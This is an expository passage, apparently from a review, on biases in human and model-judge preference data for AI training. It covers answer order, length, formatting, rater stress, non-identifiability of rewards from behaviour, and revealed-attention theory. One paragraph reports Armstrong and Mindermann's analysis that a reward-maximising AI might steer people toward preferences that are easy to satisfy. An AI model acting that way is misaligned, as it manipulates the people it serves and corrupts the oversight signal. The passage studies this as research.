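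The order of the answers also affects better judges, but not always in the same direction. When order decided its verdict, the largest PaLM 2 model nearly always favoured the first answer, whereas GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. A correction based on one judge could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

Order matters most when the answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had model judges compare essays that people had graded from 1 to 6, and found that inconsistency was concentrated among essays of similar quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers 50 times each. Their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but they still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts on a question went against their own majority. This rate varied widely between questions.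 The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. Yagubyan randomised the order between repeats, so these figures mix the effect of order with chance.

The wording of the instructions can also change a rater's answer. When Yagubyan paraphrased the judges' instructions, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The wording is a frame if both versions mean the same thing.

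### Length and formatting

Length is harder to classify than order. A longer answer may contain more useful information or only look more thorough, and we cannot tell which from most datasets.

People choose the longer answer somewhat more often in several datasets. PRIMEAPE's annotators did so in 60.2% of comparisons. In PARIKSHA, the tendency grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because some very long answers contained gibberish. Bansal and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in average length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Raters do not seem to have the same taste for length in every task.

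Model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of the PRIMEAPE comparisons, 4.7 percentage points more often than people judging the same pairs. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two answers were similar in length, but when one was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 points more often. In PARIKSHA, however, people favoured longer answers slightly more than the model judge. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found a sharper contrast on a Reddit forum about academic life, where users tended to vote for concise, informal replies and GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones.

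These gaps show that people and model judges use length differently, but not which of them is right. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data, so the figures do not isolate the effect of extra words. Tripathi and colleagues came closer to isolating it by making answers wordier while trying to keep their quality the same, but they tested only model judges.

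Formatting raises the same difficulty. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French website where the public compares chatbots. Models that used more formatting tended to win more often. When the researchers adjusted the rankings for style, the models that formatted most fell furthest (correlation −0.98). We can't tell from this correlation whether the formatting helped readers or only impressed them. The adjustment subtracts an estimated benefit of formatting from each model's rating, so the models that format most must lose the most in either case.

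*What Wins a Vote?* concludes that separating the effect of presentation from the effect of content would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the formatting is a frame, because it makes an answer seem more accurate or complete than it is, or relevant information, because it makes the answer easier to read.

Training can exaggerate such preferences, whatever their cause. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model trained on English comparisons in which people tended to prefer longer answers. A chatbot trained with that reward model wrote answers far longer than those in the reward model's training data, and used much more formatting. The raters had preferred somewhat longer answers to shorter ones, but they had not said they would like even longer ones.

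Developers who find that a reward model favours long answers cannot assume that the people who labelled its data did, because the bias can have another source. Wu reversed half of the labels at random, which removed any information about what people preferred. The smaller reward model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

### The rater's state

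A rater's condition may affect their choices even when everything on the screen stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They describe a way to audit this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. Most of their evidence about working conditions comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

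In a simple model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a comforting answer by δ, so the overall probability rises by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. This gives the comforting answer a score advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, which adding more raters would not remove.

Training could then amplify it. In the standard mathematical model of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of producing the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. If λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. All these values are illustrative.

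Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that raters' preference for validation should grow as they see more distressing material, but testing this would require records of individual raters, which companies rarely publish. They also predict that chatbots will show the comforting style most strongly when responding to grief or loneliness and least when answering factual questions. The proposed audit would sample at least five answers to each of 200 prompts and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings.

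Even a positive result would not show that strained raters were the cause, since a company may deliberately train its chatbot to be warm. The planned pilot is also limited because it would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, whose developers used GPT-4o rather than people to rate the new comparisons for the preference-training stage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of their measurements. A direct test would have raters judge the same pairs under ordinary and stressful conditions, which the two researchers say would need ethical review.

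If strain does shift choices, it would often act like a frame, because a rater's exhaustion has no bearing on how well an answer serves someone else. But a distressed rater might be a better judge of what comforts a distressed user. A developer who removed the whole shift would then lose some relevant information and could make the chatbot worse for the people who most need comfort.

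## Can feedback alone settle what a rater values?

To tell whether a strained rater made a mistake or a useful judgement, a developer needs to know what the rater wanted and how they turned it into a choice, but the data contain only the choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that choices alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they choose, even if the data cover what the person would do in every possible situation.

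### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, which stands for what the person wants. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention. The Boltzmann choice rule is one planner, and "buy the best packet you notice" is another. If π is the person's behaviour across all situations, then

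p(R) = π.

The learner knows the behaviour π and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. The theorem is that for any π and any R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, and so produces π when it receives R.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that no observation can rule out a reward function unless some planners are ruled out first.

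Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as whether a constant has been added to every value. Others disappear if the learner watches someone act optimally in enough different environments. Watching an imperfect person in more environments might not help, because the policy π already describes what they would do in all of them.

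### Three explanations that fit everything

Suppose the peanut shopper from earlier always buys the flashy packet instead of the dull one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to the shopper and adds two other explanations.

| Explanation | How the shopper decides | Value of flashy packet | Value of dull packet |
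|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (degenerate) | Buys the flashy packet whatever the values are | 0 | 0 |
| Fully rational (degenerate) | Buys the packet worth more | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse (degenerate) | Buys the packet worth less | −1 | 0 |
| Inattentive | Buys the best packet they notice, and notices only the flashy one | 0 | 1 |
| Inattentive, reversed | Buys the worst packet they notice, and notices only the flashy one | 0 | −1 |

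All five explanations predict the same purchases, but they imply different ways to help. A robot that believes the fully rational explanation will fetch more flashy packets, one that believes the perverse explanation will hide them, and one that believes the indifferent explanation has no reason to do anything.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They compare the programs for the behaviour, a degenerate pair and any other pair that fits.

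A program that describes a fitting pair can also produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. So, for some small constant c,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

A program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe a degenerate pair. For the fully rational pair, it gives a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds the instruction to pick the highest value. So

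K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias acts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple rule that separates preferences from errors.

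The reversed explanations don't depend on that conjecture. Given a planner and a set of values that together fit the feedback, anyone can flip the sign of every value and have the planner flip the signs back before deciding. This adds only a few symbols to the program, so a preference for short programs barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity fail too. Counting the program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs simple, at least if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not exclude these pairs, because each pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude them, but one could still meet this requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using a different degenerate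 pair for each group.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true explanation and every rival takes millions of symbols. Switching from one language to another changes each program's length by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. This limits the theorem but gives a developer little help, because designing a language that favours the true explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

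Explanations of comparable length can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a sign flip that adds 10 bits makes the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less likely. But flipping the signs twice restores the original, so which of the two is shorter can depend on the language used to describe them.

### How much could a wrong guess cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted reward signals. Suppose an AI system knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever behaviour it adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

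max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

In the peanut example, the largest possible regret is 2, from buying a packet worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A robot that always buys the same packet risks a regret of 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Without assumptions about the planner, this remains true even if the robot watches the shopper for years. Typical regret could be far smaller, since most people do not do the reverse of what they want, but relying on that means making an assumption about the planner.

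### Unlimited inattention explains any choice

Inattention alone can cause the same problem. Suppose a person always picks the best option they consider, and let c(M) be the option they pick from menu M. If we place no restriction on what the person considers, we can suppose they considered only c(M) from each menu M. Every possible ranking of the options then predicts the observed choice from every menu.

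The same is true of percentages, as the 70–30 example showed. Economists therefore restrict how consideration can vary. For instance, they may assume an attention filter, which means that removing an ignored option doesn't change the consideration set.

Attention, unlike planners in general, leaves some traces that researchers can observe. The mouse-tracking study described earlier recorded which words each rater uncovered. A rater's choice reveals which answer they prefer if they weighed both answers and if they pick the better of the options they weigh. The recording can provide evidence that a rater weighed both, although uncovering a word does not prove that the rater took it in. But it cannot show whether the rater picks the better one, because a rater who always picks the worse answer would leave the same traces.

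### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about rewards or planners that one cannot infer from observation alone. They note that people constantly judge what others want and when others are acting irrationally, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some of these assumptions to reach such agreement.

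One of their examples is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her preferences about who wins are exactly opposite in the two cases, but she calls in both.

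If we could inspect Alice's reasoning, we could tell the motives apart, because one calculation uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour, but we would still have to know what each step refers to. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue money and affection.

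*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more optimistic view, arguing that our values are connected, so a learner can infer some from others. Someone who wants to avoid flu, for example, will probably value a flu vaccination. This could greatly reduce the amount of feedback a learner needs, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. A person who wanted to catch flu would have reason to avoid the vaccine, so the same connections hold when every value is reversed. The learner still has to assume that people are usually competent at getting what they want.

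### Assumptions that can be checked

If a learner already knows what someone wants, it can use their choices to study how they decide. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. With some further restrictions, they could infer what the servers believed about their chances when aiming in different directions. They attributed the servers' poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

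*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses the same approach for laboratory experiments in which people chose between two options under uncertainty and earned a reward for being right. The researchers cannot separate the reward from random error using choices alone, but once they treat the reward as known, they can recover both the amount of error and people's beliefs.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between rewards and behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. A developer could adapt this by paying raters to find factual errors and recording which ones they miss. To use the results elsewhere, the developer would have to assume that raters overlook the same things when they judge tone or tact, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

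Some assumptions can also be tested against the choices. Rawat and Rust describe a way to test whether choices are consistent with rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of information against the cost of getting it. If no combination of reward and attention cost can reproduce the choices, the assumption is wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that other planners will always fit the same choices.

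### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

Another approach is to build particular errors into the learner's model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a person walking to lunch on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Their learner uses Bayes' rule to give a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, random error and attitudes to delay.

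The model of delay is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person prefers the $110. This preference reverses as the date approaches. A "naive" walker sets off for the cafe and gives in to temptation when passing the donut store, while a "sophisticated" walker foresees this and takes a longer route.

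The learner can also explain a choice by a false belief. If someone walks past the closed noodle shop and ends up at the cafe, they may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. If they go to the more distant donut store, they may not have known about the nearer one. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these two walks. For each walk, people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

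In another test, the simulated person chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, partly because one of the routes made sense as a way to avoid temptation. A learner without a model of temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% judged that the person preferred the cafe. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split. It shows that the judges did not all assume the most frequent choice was the preferred one, but it gives little support to the learner's exact estimate.

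Agreement with human judges also shows only that the learner's assumptions match those people make about each other. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for other standards of success. Their method covers only the errors its designers included, so it may misclassify an unlisted bias as a preference. It still improves on treating every departure from the best choice as random, because it can leave open whether someone did not want an option or did not know about it.

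### What sets of compatible rewards can tell us

In recent work, researchers often keep every reward function that fits the feedback and look for what they all have in common. This applies the partial identification described earlier to reward functions.

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that, under a standard choice rule, a person's behaviour over time determines their reward function only up to a "potential", which assigns each state an amount that the person in effect gains on entering and gives back on leaving. In Rawat and Rust's example, a model that sets the value of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits their behaviour perfectly, but these values generally differ from the true ones.

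Economists usually solve this by assuming they know the value of one action in each state. Researchers studying readers of serial fiction, for instance, set the value of quitting to zero. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but may wrongly predict what people would do under new conditions. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the choice rule is right.

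Often a developer does not need the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved that the remaining ambiguity is harmless exactly when every reward function that fits the data settles the developer's question the same way. In the earlier example with 100 raters, assuming that at most 20 had read only one answer left a score gap between 0 and 2.2 in favour of answer A. A developer who only has to choose between the answers can pick A, because it is at least as good throughout that range.

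A developer who needs the size of the gap can use a method from *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), which chooses the estimate whose largest possible error is smallest. Here that estimate is 1.1, the middle of the range, and it can be wrong by at most 1.1. Lazzati and Metelli call this largest error the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. The developer can use it to decide whether to collect more feedback, but it is valid only if the true reward is in the set. If any number of raters may have read only one answer, the range and the possible error have no limits.

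Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply the idea to people who make mistakes. For each person, the designer declares a bound ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best available. The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every bound, so observing more people never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can come close to the right one even if nobody behaves nearly optimally. This requires people's behaviour to vary enough and the bounds to be close to their real errors.

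In the peanut example, we can fix the scale as Kim and colleagues do, by requiring the two packets' values to be nonnegative and add up to 1. If the shopper always buys the flashy packet and we declare a bound of ε = 0.2, the dull packet can be worth at most 0.6. But a shopper who cares only about value and overlooks the dull packet loses the full 1 on every purchase, so this bound would exclude their true preference. The correct bound would have to be ε = 1, which excludes no preferences. The declared bound is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although a developer may find it easier to defend than a complete model of human error.

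Kim and colleagues also proved that two standard methods can infer badly wrong rewards from data that their own method uses to recover the rewards almost exactly. One of the standard methods is based on a Boltzmann-style choice rule, and the other on ranking people's performances. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so it does not show how often the standard methods fail in practice.

Beliefs can enter the calculation in a similar way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person judges an outcome by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. Suppose a rater misses an error in the last paragraph of a helpful answer and scores the answer 5. That score shows the value of helpfulness but not how much the rater minds errors. If the rater gives 2 to an equally helpful answer with an obvious error in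 its first line, the learner can infer that noticing an error lowers the rater's score by 3. The first answer should therefore have scored 2 as well.

Lang and Forré proved exactly what remains unknown in general. It is the set

Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where V contains the feature values that the learner considers possible, ker E contains the changes to those values that would leave all the rater's feedback the same, and Λ converts these changes into differences in the true value of outcomes. The ambiguity vanishes if everything that affects the true value also affects some of the feedback. In the example, the rater has to notice an error at least once.

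The learner must know what the rater believed, or at least have a model flexible enough to represent those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model, but they have not tested this. They also note that a model with a single feature called "goodness" will always fit, but specifying how much goodness each outcome contains would require already knowing what the rater values.

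How much a learner can recover about a rater's preferences depends on what it assumes about the rater's errors. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film viewer who is still discovering what they like. If the learner assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can find the viewer's favourite genre but cannot reliably tell how much they like the others. If it assumes that the viewer becomes Boltzmann-rational, with a known β, it can also estimate the gaps between genres, because the viewer keeps choosing less-liked genres at rates that reflect their value.

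*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful systems even though its rewards are only partially identified. But it warns against treating those rewards as a measure of people's welfare without further assumptions about what they represent.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

All these methods assume that the person has a preference and that errors hide it. The psychologist Paul Slovic challenged that assumption in his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*. He argued that people often form a preference when asked for one, in a way that depends on the question. The preference reversals described earlier are a central piece of evidence, and they suggest that there may be no earlier ranking for either the price or the choice to distort.

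The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a related objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticised economists who try to recover the choices a person would make without errors. They argued that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the reward corresponds to the inner agent's preferences and the planner to the shell.

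A cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which is displayed at the front. The usual explanation is that the display exploits a lapse of attention or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that a customer with perfect attention and self-control might still want whichever food is at the front. That customer would have made no mistake in reasoning, so correcting mistakes would not reveal which food they "really" prefer.

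This problem is more serious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Under their theorem, one pair of planner and reward could still be correct, even if no one can tell which from behaviour. If the customer has no preference apart from the display, there is no correct reward to find, so better data or assumptions cannot help.

The evidence suggests that this is true of some choices but not most. In the kidney study, people usually repeated their choices, especially when one patient was clearly ahead. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets had almost identical average payoffs, so the reversals are weak evidence about choices between options that differ greatly. In the social security experiment, irrelevant digits changed the prices people offered, but nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. People may therefore have a stable ranking of clearly different answers even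 if they have no stable scores for them and no settled view of close cases.

Another view is that the learner should try to predict a person's considered judgement, which is what they would conclude with the relevant facts, enough time and a chance to hear objections. The person need not hold this conclusion before they start thinking. Xing's model of attention takes this approach by measuring value after full deliberation. To check whether such a judgement exists, a developer could give several groups the same question with the arguments in different orders and see whether they reach similar conclusions.

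Feedback alone may not settle what a rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. They may have corrected a mistake, or the experimenters may have persuaded them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values, and so doubt that a learner can simply rely on people's assessments of themselves.

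*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the broader objection that facts about what people chose or said cannot establish what ought to be chosen. It argues that even representing someone's values with a single utility function is a moral commitment. The objection matters most if developers claim that their system has learned what is right. A developer who only wants to predict what users would endorse on reflection is asking a factual question, although choosing that goal is still a value judgement.

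Considered judgement also becomes a poor target if the AI system controls how people reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a system that can change what people do and that assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever people do afterwards is what they want. If the system maximises expected reward, it may gain by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Developers who use considered judgement as the target therefore need to prevent the system from choosing which facts and arguments people see.

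## What do changes in the menu reveal about attention and preference?

If a rater may overlook any of the options, their choices are consistent with every ranking. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) showed in *Revealed Attention* that one mild restriction on what people overlook makes it possible to recover some of their preferences by comparing choices from menus that differ by a single option.

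### Attention filters

Let Γ(S) be the set of options that a person considers on menu S, and let S∖x be the same menu without option x. The rule Γ is an attention filter if, for every menu S and every option x on it,

Γ(S∖x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Removing an option that the person ignored does not change which options they consider. The person picks their favourite from Γ(S), the options they consider from menu S, using a ranking that stays the same on every menu. The analyst sees only the choice, c(S).

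Several ordinary kinds of inattention meet this condition. A computer buyer who has never heard of a certain model, and does not suspect that there are models they don't know about, will not notice when that model goes out of stock. Someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers will look at the same three if the fifth cheapest closes down. If one of the three closes, they will look at the fourth cheapest as well, but the condition allows this because they had considered the supplier that closed.

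People who deliberately choose what to inspect also meet the condition. Suppose a shopper knows that a, b, c and d are available but inspects only a and b because the others do not seem worth the effort. If d disappears, the shopper has no reason to drop a or b, or to start inspecting c, which they could have inspected before. Masatlioglu and colleagues note one exception, which can arise when the menu carries information. If the presence of d had made c seem unlikely to be a good option, the shopper might inspect c once d is gone.

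### From a changed choice to a preference

Suppose a person chooses x from a menu, then switches to something else when we remove y, an option they did not choose. Their ranking has not changed and x is still available, so they must now be considering a different set of options. Under an attention filter, removing an option they had ignored would not change that set, so they must have considered y on the original menu. Since they chose x anyway, they prefer x to y.

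Write x P y if the choices contain such a case, meaning that for some menu T,

c(T) = x and c(T∖y) ≠ x.

Rankings are transitive, so x P y and y P z together show that the person prefers x to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove in their revealed-preference theorem that the choices reveal only these direct comparisons and the chains they form. For any other two options, the choices are consistent with either ranking.

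To see why, take any ranking that agrees with every P comparison. If the person considers only the option they choose and everything ranked below it on each menu, they will make exactly the observed choices. This rule is also an attention filter, because removing an ignored option does not change which options the person considers. The ignored option ranks above the chosen one, so the data cannot contain a P comparison that favours the chosen option over it. Removing the ignored option therefore leaves the choice unchanged, along with the options ranked below it.

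Choices can also reveal inattention. If someone's choices show that they prefer x to y, but they pick y from a menu containing x, they must have overlooked x.

The model is testable because some patterns of choice contradict it. The standard test of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires every group of options S to contain a best option x*. Whenever x* is on a menu and the person chooses something from S, they must choose x*. Masatlioglu and colleagues weaken this requirement by applying it only to menus where removing x* would change the choice, since that change shows that the person had noticed x*. They prove that some ranking and some attention filter can explain the choices exactly when the choices satisfy the weaker axiom, or equivalently, when the P comparisons never form a cycle.

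This test is easy to pass. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, point out that the model fits every possible pattern of choices among three options. With four options it fits 324 of 864 patterns, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. The model cannot fail with three options because only the full menu can produce a P comparison, and all such comparisons favour the option chosen from that menu, so they cannot form a circle.

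### A cycle with two explanations

Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. Nobody who considers every option and has a fixed ranking would choose this way. Limited attention can explain the pattern in at least two ways.

| Menu | Choice | Considered, if the ranking is z, x, y | Considered, if the ranking is x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x and y | x, y and z |
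| x, y | x | x and y | x and y |
| y, z | y | y | y and z |
| x, z | z | x and z | z |

In the first explanation, z is the person's favourite, but they overlook it whenever y is present. In the second, x is the favourite and z is the worst option, and the person overlooks x only when z is the sole alternative.

Both explanations rank x above y, and by the theorem every other explanation must too. Removing y from the full menu changes the choice from x to z, so the person considered y and preferred x. Removing z from the full menu leaves the choice at x, which shows nothing about z. These choices therefore establish only one preference, x over y.

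### When a cautious rule gives the wrong answer

Many economists would rather not commit to a theory of attention. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that works directly from choices. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available, the rule does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the rule never ranks another option on the menu above the one the person picked and that, if the data cover every menu, its rankings never form a cycle.

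Even this rule can be wrong if people overlook options. In the cycle above, the person never chooses z when y is available, so the rule ranks y above z, although z may be their favourite.

Masatlioglu and colleagues built an example, retold here with snacks in place of their unnamed products, in which the rule reverses a preference. A customer likes toffee best, then crisps, then nuts, then popcorn. The shop has two aisles, each with room for two products, and the customer only ever visits the first. Crisps and popcorn come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop always puts popcorn and nuts in the first aisle when it has them, and puts toffee there only if space remains after everything else is in place.

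| In stock | In the first aisle | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps, popcorn, nuts, toffee | Popcorn, nuts | Nuts |
| Crisps, nuts, toffee | Crisps, nuts | Crisps |
| Crisps, toffee | Crisps, toffee | Toffee |
| Crisps, popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |

Whenever the shop has popcorn, the crisps are in the second aisle, so the customer never buys crisps when popcorn is in stock. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks popcorn as better for this customer than crisps, when crisps are actually better.

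The theorem gives correct results here. When popcorn sells out, the customer switches from nuts to crisps, so they prefer nuts to popcorn. When nuts then sell out, they switch from crisps to toffee, so they prefer crisps to nuts, and therefore also to popcorn. The inference is valid because the customer's attention is a filter, since the first aisle stays the same when something in the second sells out. But the theorem cannot rank toffee, the customer's favourite, because no change in the stock produces a P comparison involving it.

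In cases like this, Bernheim and Rangel would exclude any choice in which the person was wrong about what was available. They suggest identifying these choices with evidence from outside the choice data, such as a test of the person's knowledge. If we knew that the customer never visits the second aisle, we could discard every purchase made while it held stock. The customer's choices from the five remaining menus, each a pair that fits in the first aisle, rank toffee first, then crisps, nuts and popcorn. This method recovers more of the customer's preferences than the theorem does, but someone has to find out where the customer looked.

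### The attraction effect

An option that almost nobody wants can change what people choose, as Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each choice had a target and a competitor, each better than the other in one respect. In one beer question, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and scored 50 out of 100 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy that was worse than the target but still better than the competitor in one respect, such as a beer that cost $1.80 and scored 40.

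Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy, but its presence raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This attraction effect contradicts the Boltzmann choice rule more sharply than the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", because under that rule a new option can only lower the probability of the existing ones.

Huber and colleagues offered several explanations. A beer that scores 40 may make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller, or people may settle for the target because it is better than the decoy, which makes the decision easy. A decoy that scored 30 worked no better than one that scored 40, which suggests that a wider range of quality is not the whole explanation.

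Limited attention is another possibility. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Donald Lehmann and Yigang Pan, in which new products changed which existing products people considered. Suppose a student picks the competitor over the target when only those two beers are offered, but picks the target when the decoy is added. Perhaps the student likes the target best but overlooks it until the decoy draws attention to it. An attention filter can produce the same choices if the student likes the competitor best but the decoy draws attention away from it. The theorem establishes only that the student prefers the target to the decoy, which was already obvious. It doesn't establish whether the decoy helped or misled the student.

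The experiment also shows a practical difficulty with the theorem, which assumes that a person always makes the same choice from the same menu. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Leaving aside the few who had picked a decoy, they switched between target and competitor in 109 of 541 choices. In 69 of these, the student had chosen the target only when the decoy was present, as the attraction effect predicts, but the other 40 switches went the opposite way. If random switching is equally common in both directions, about 80 of the 109 switches were noise, yet under the theorem all 109 would count as evidence of a preference.

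No published experiment appears to have tested for the attraction effect in human raters of AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from research on search engines. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier study by Carsten Eickhoff in which paid online workers judged how relevant documents were, and could rate a document more relevant when a decoy appeared beside it. A pilot study, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023), found that people were more likely to click on a search result, and rated it more useful, when a decoy was present. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect in older language models choosing between job candidates, but this is weak evidence about people.

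The effect may be weaker for chatbot answers than for beers described by two numbers. In later consumer experiments, it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a score. A rater who reads two long answers and a worse version of one may not notice which answer the worse version resembles.

### What pairs of answers reveal

The theorem of Masatlioglu and colleagues has a direct consequence for AI training, which they do not discuss. A P comparison requires a menu that still offers a choice after we remove an unchosen option. Removing one of two answers leaves no choice to make, so a pair never yields a P comparison.

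Under this model, pairwise comparisons alone reveal no preferences, however many are collected. Suppose a rater has compared every possible pair among 100 answers, making 4,950 choices. In each pair, the rater could have considered only the answer they chose, and on any larger menu they might consider everything. That is a valid attention filter, and it fits all 4,950 choices whatever the rater's true ranking is.

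They are informative only if the developer assumes, as is normal in reward-model training, that the rater considered both answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French chatbot-comparison website, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

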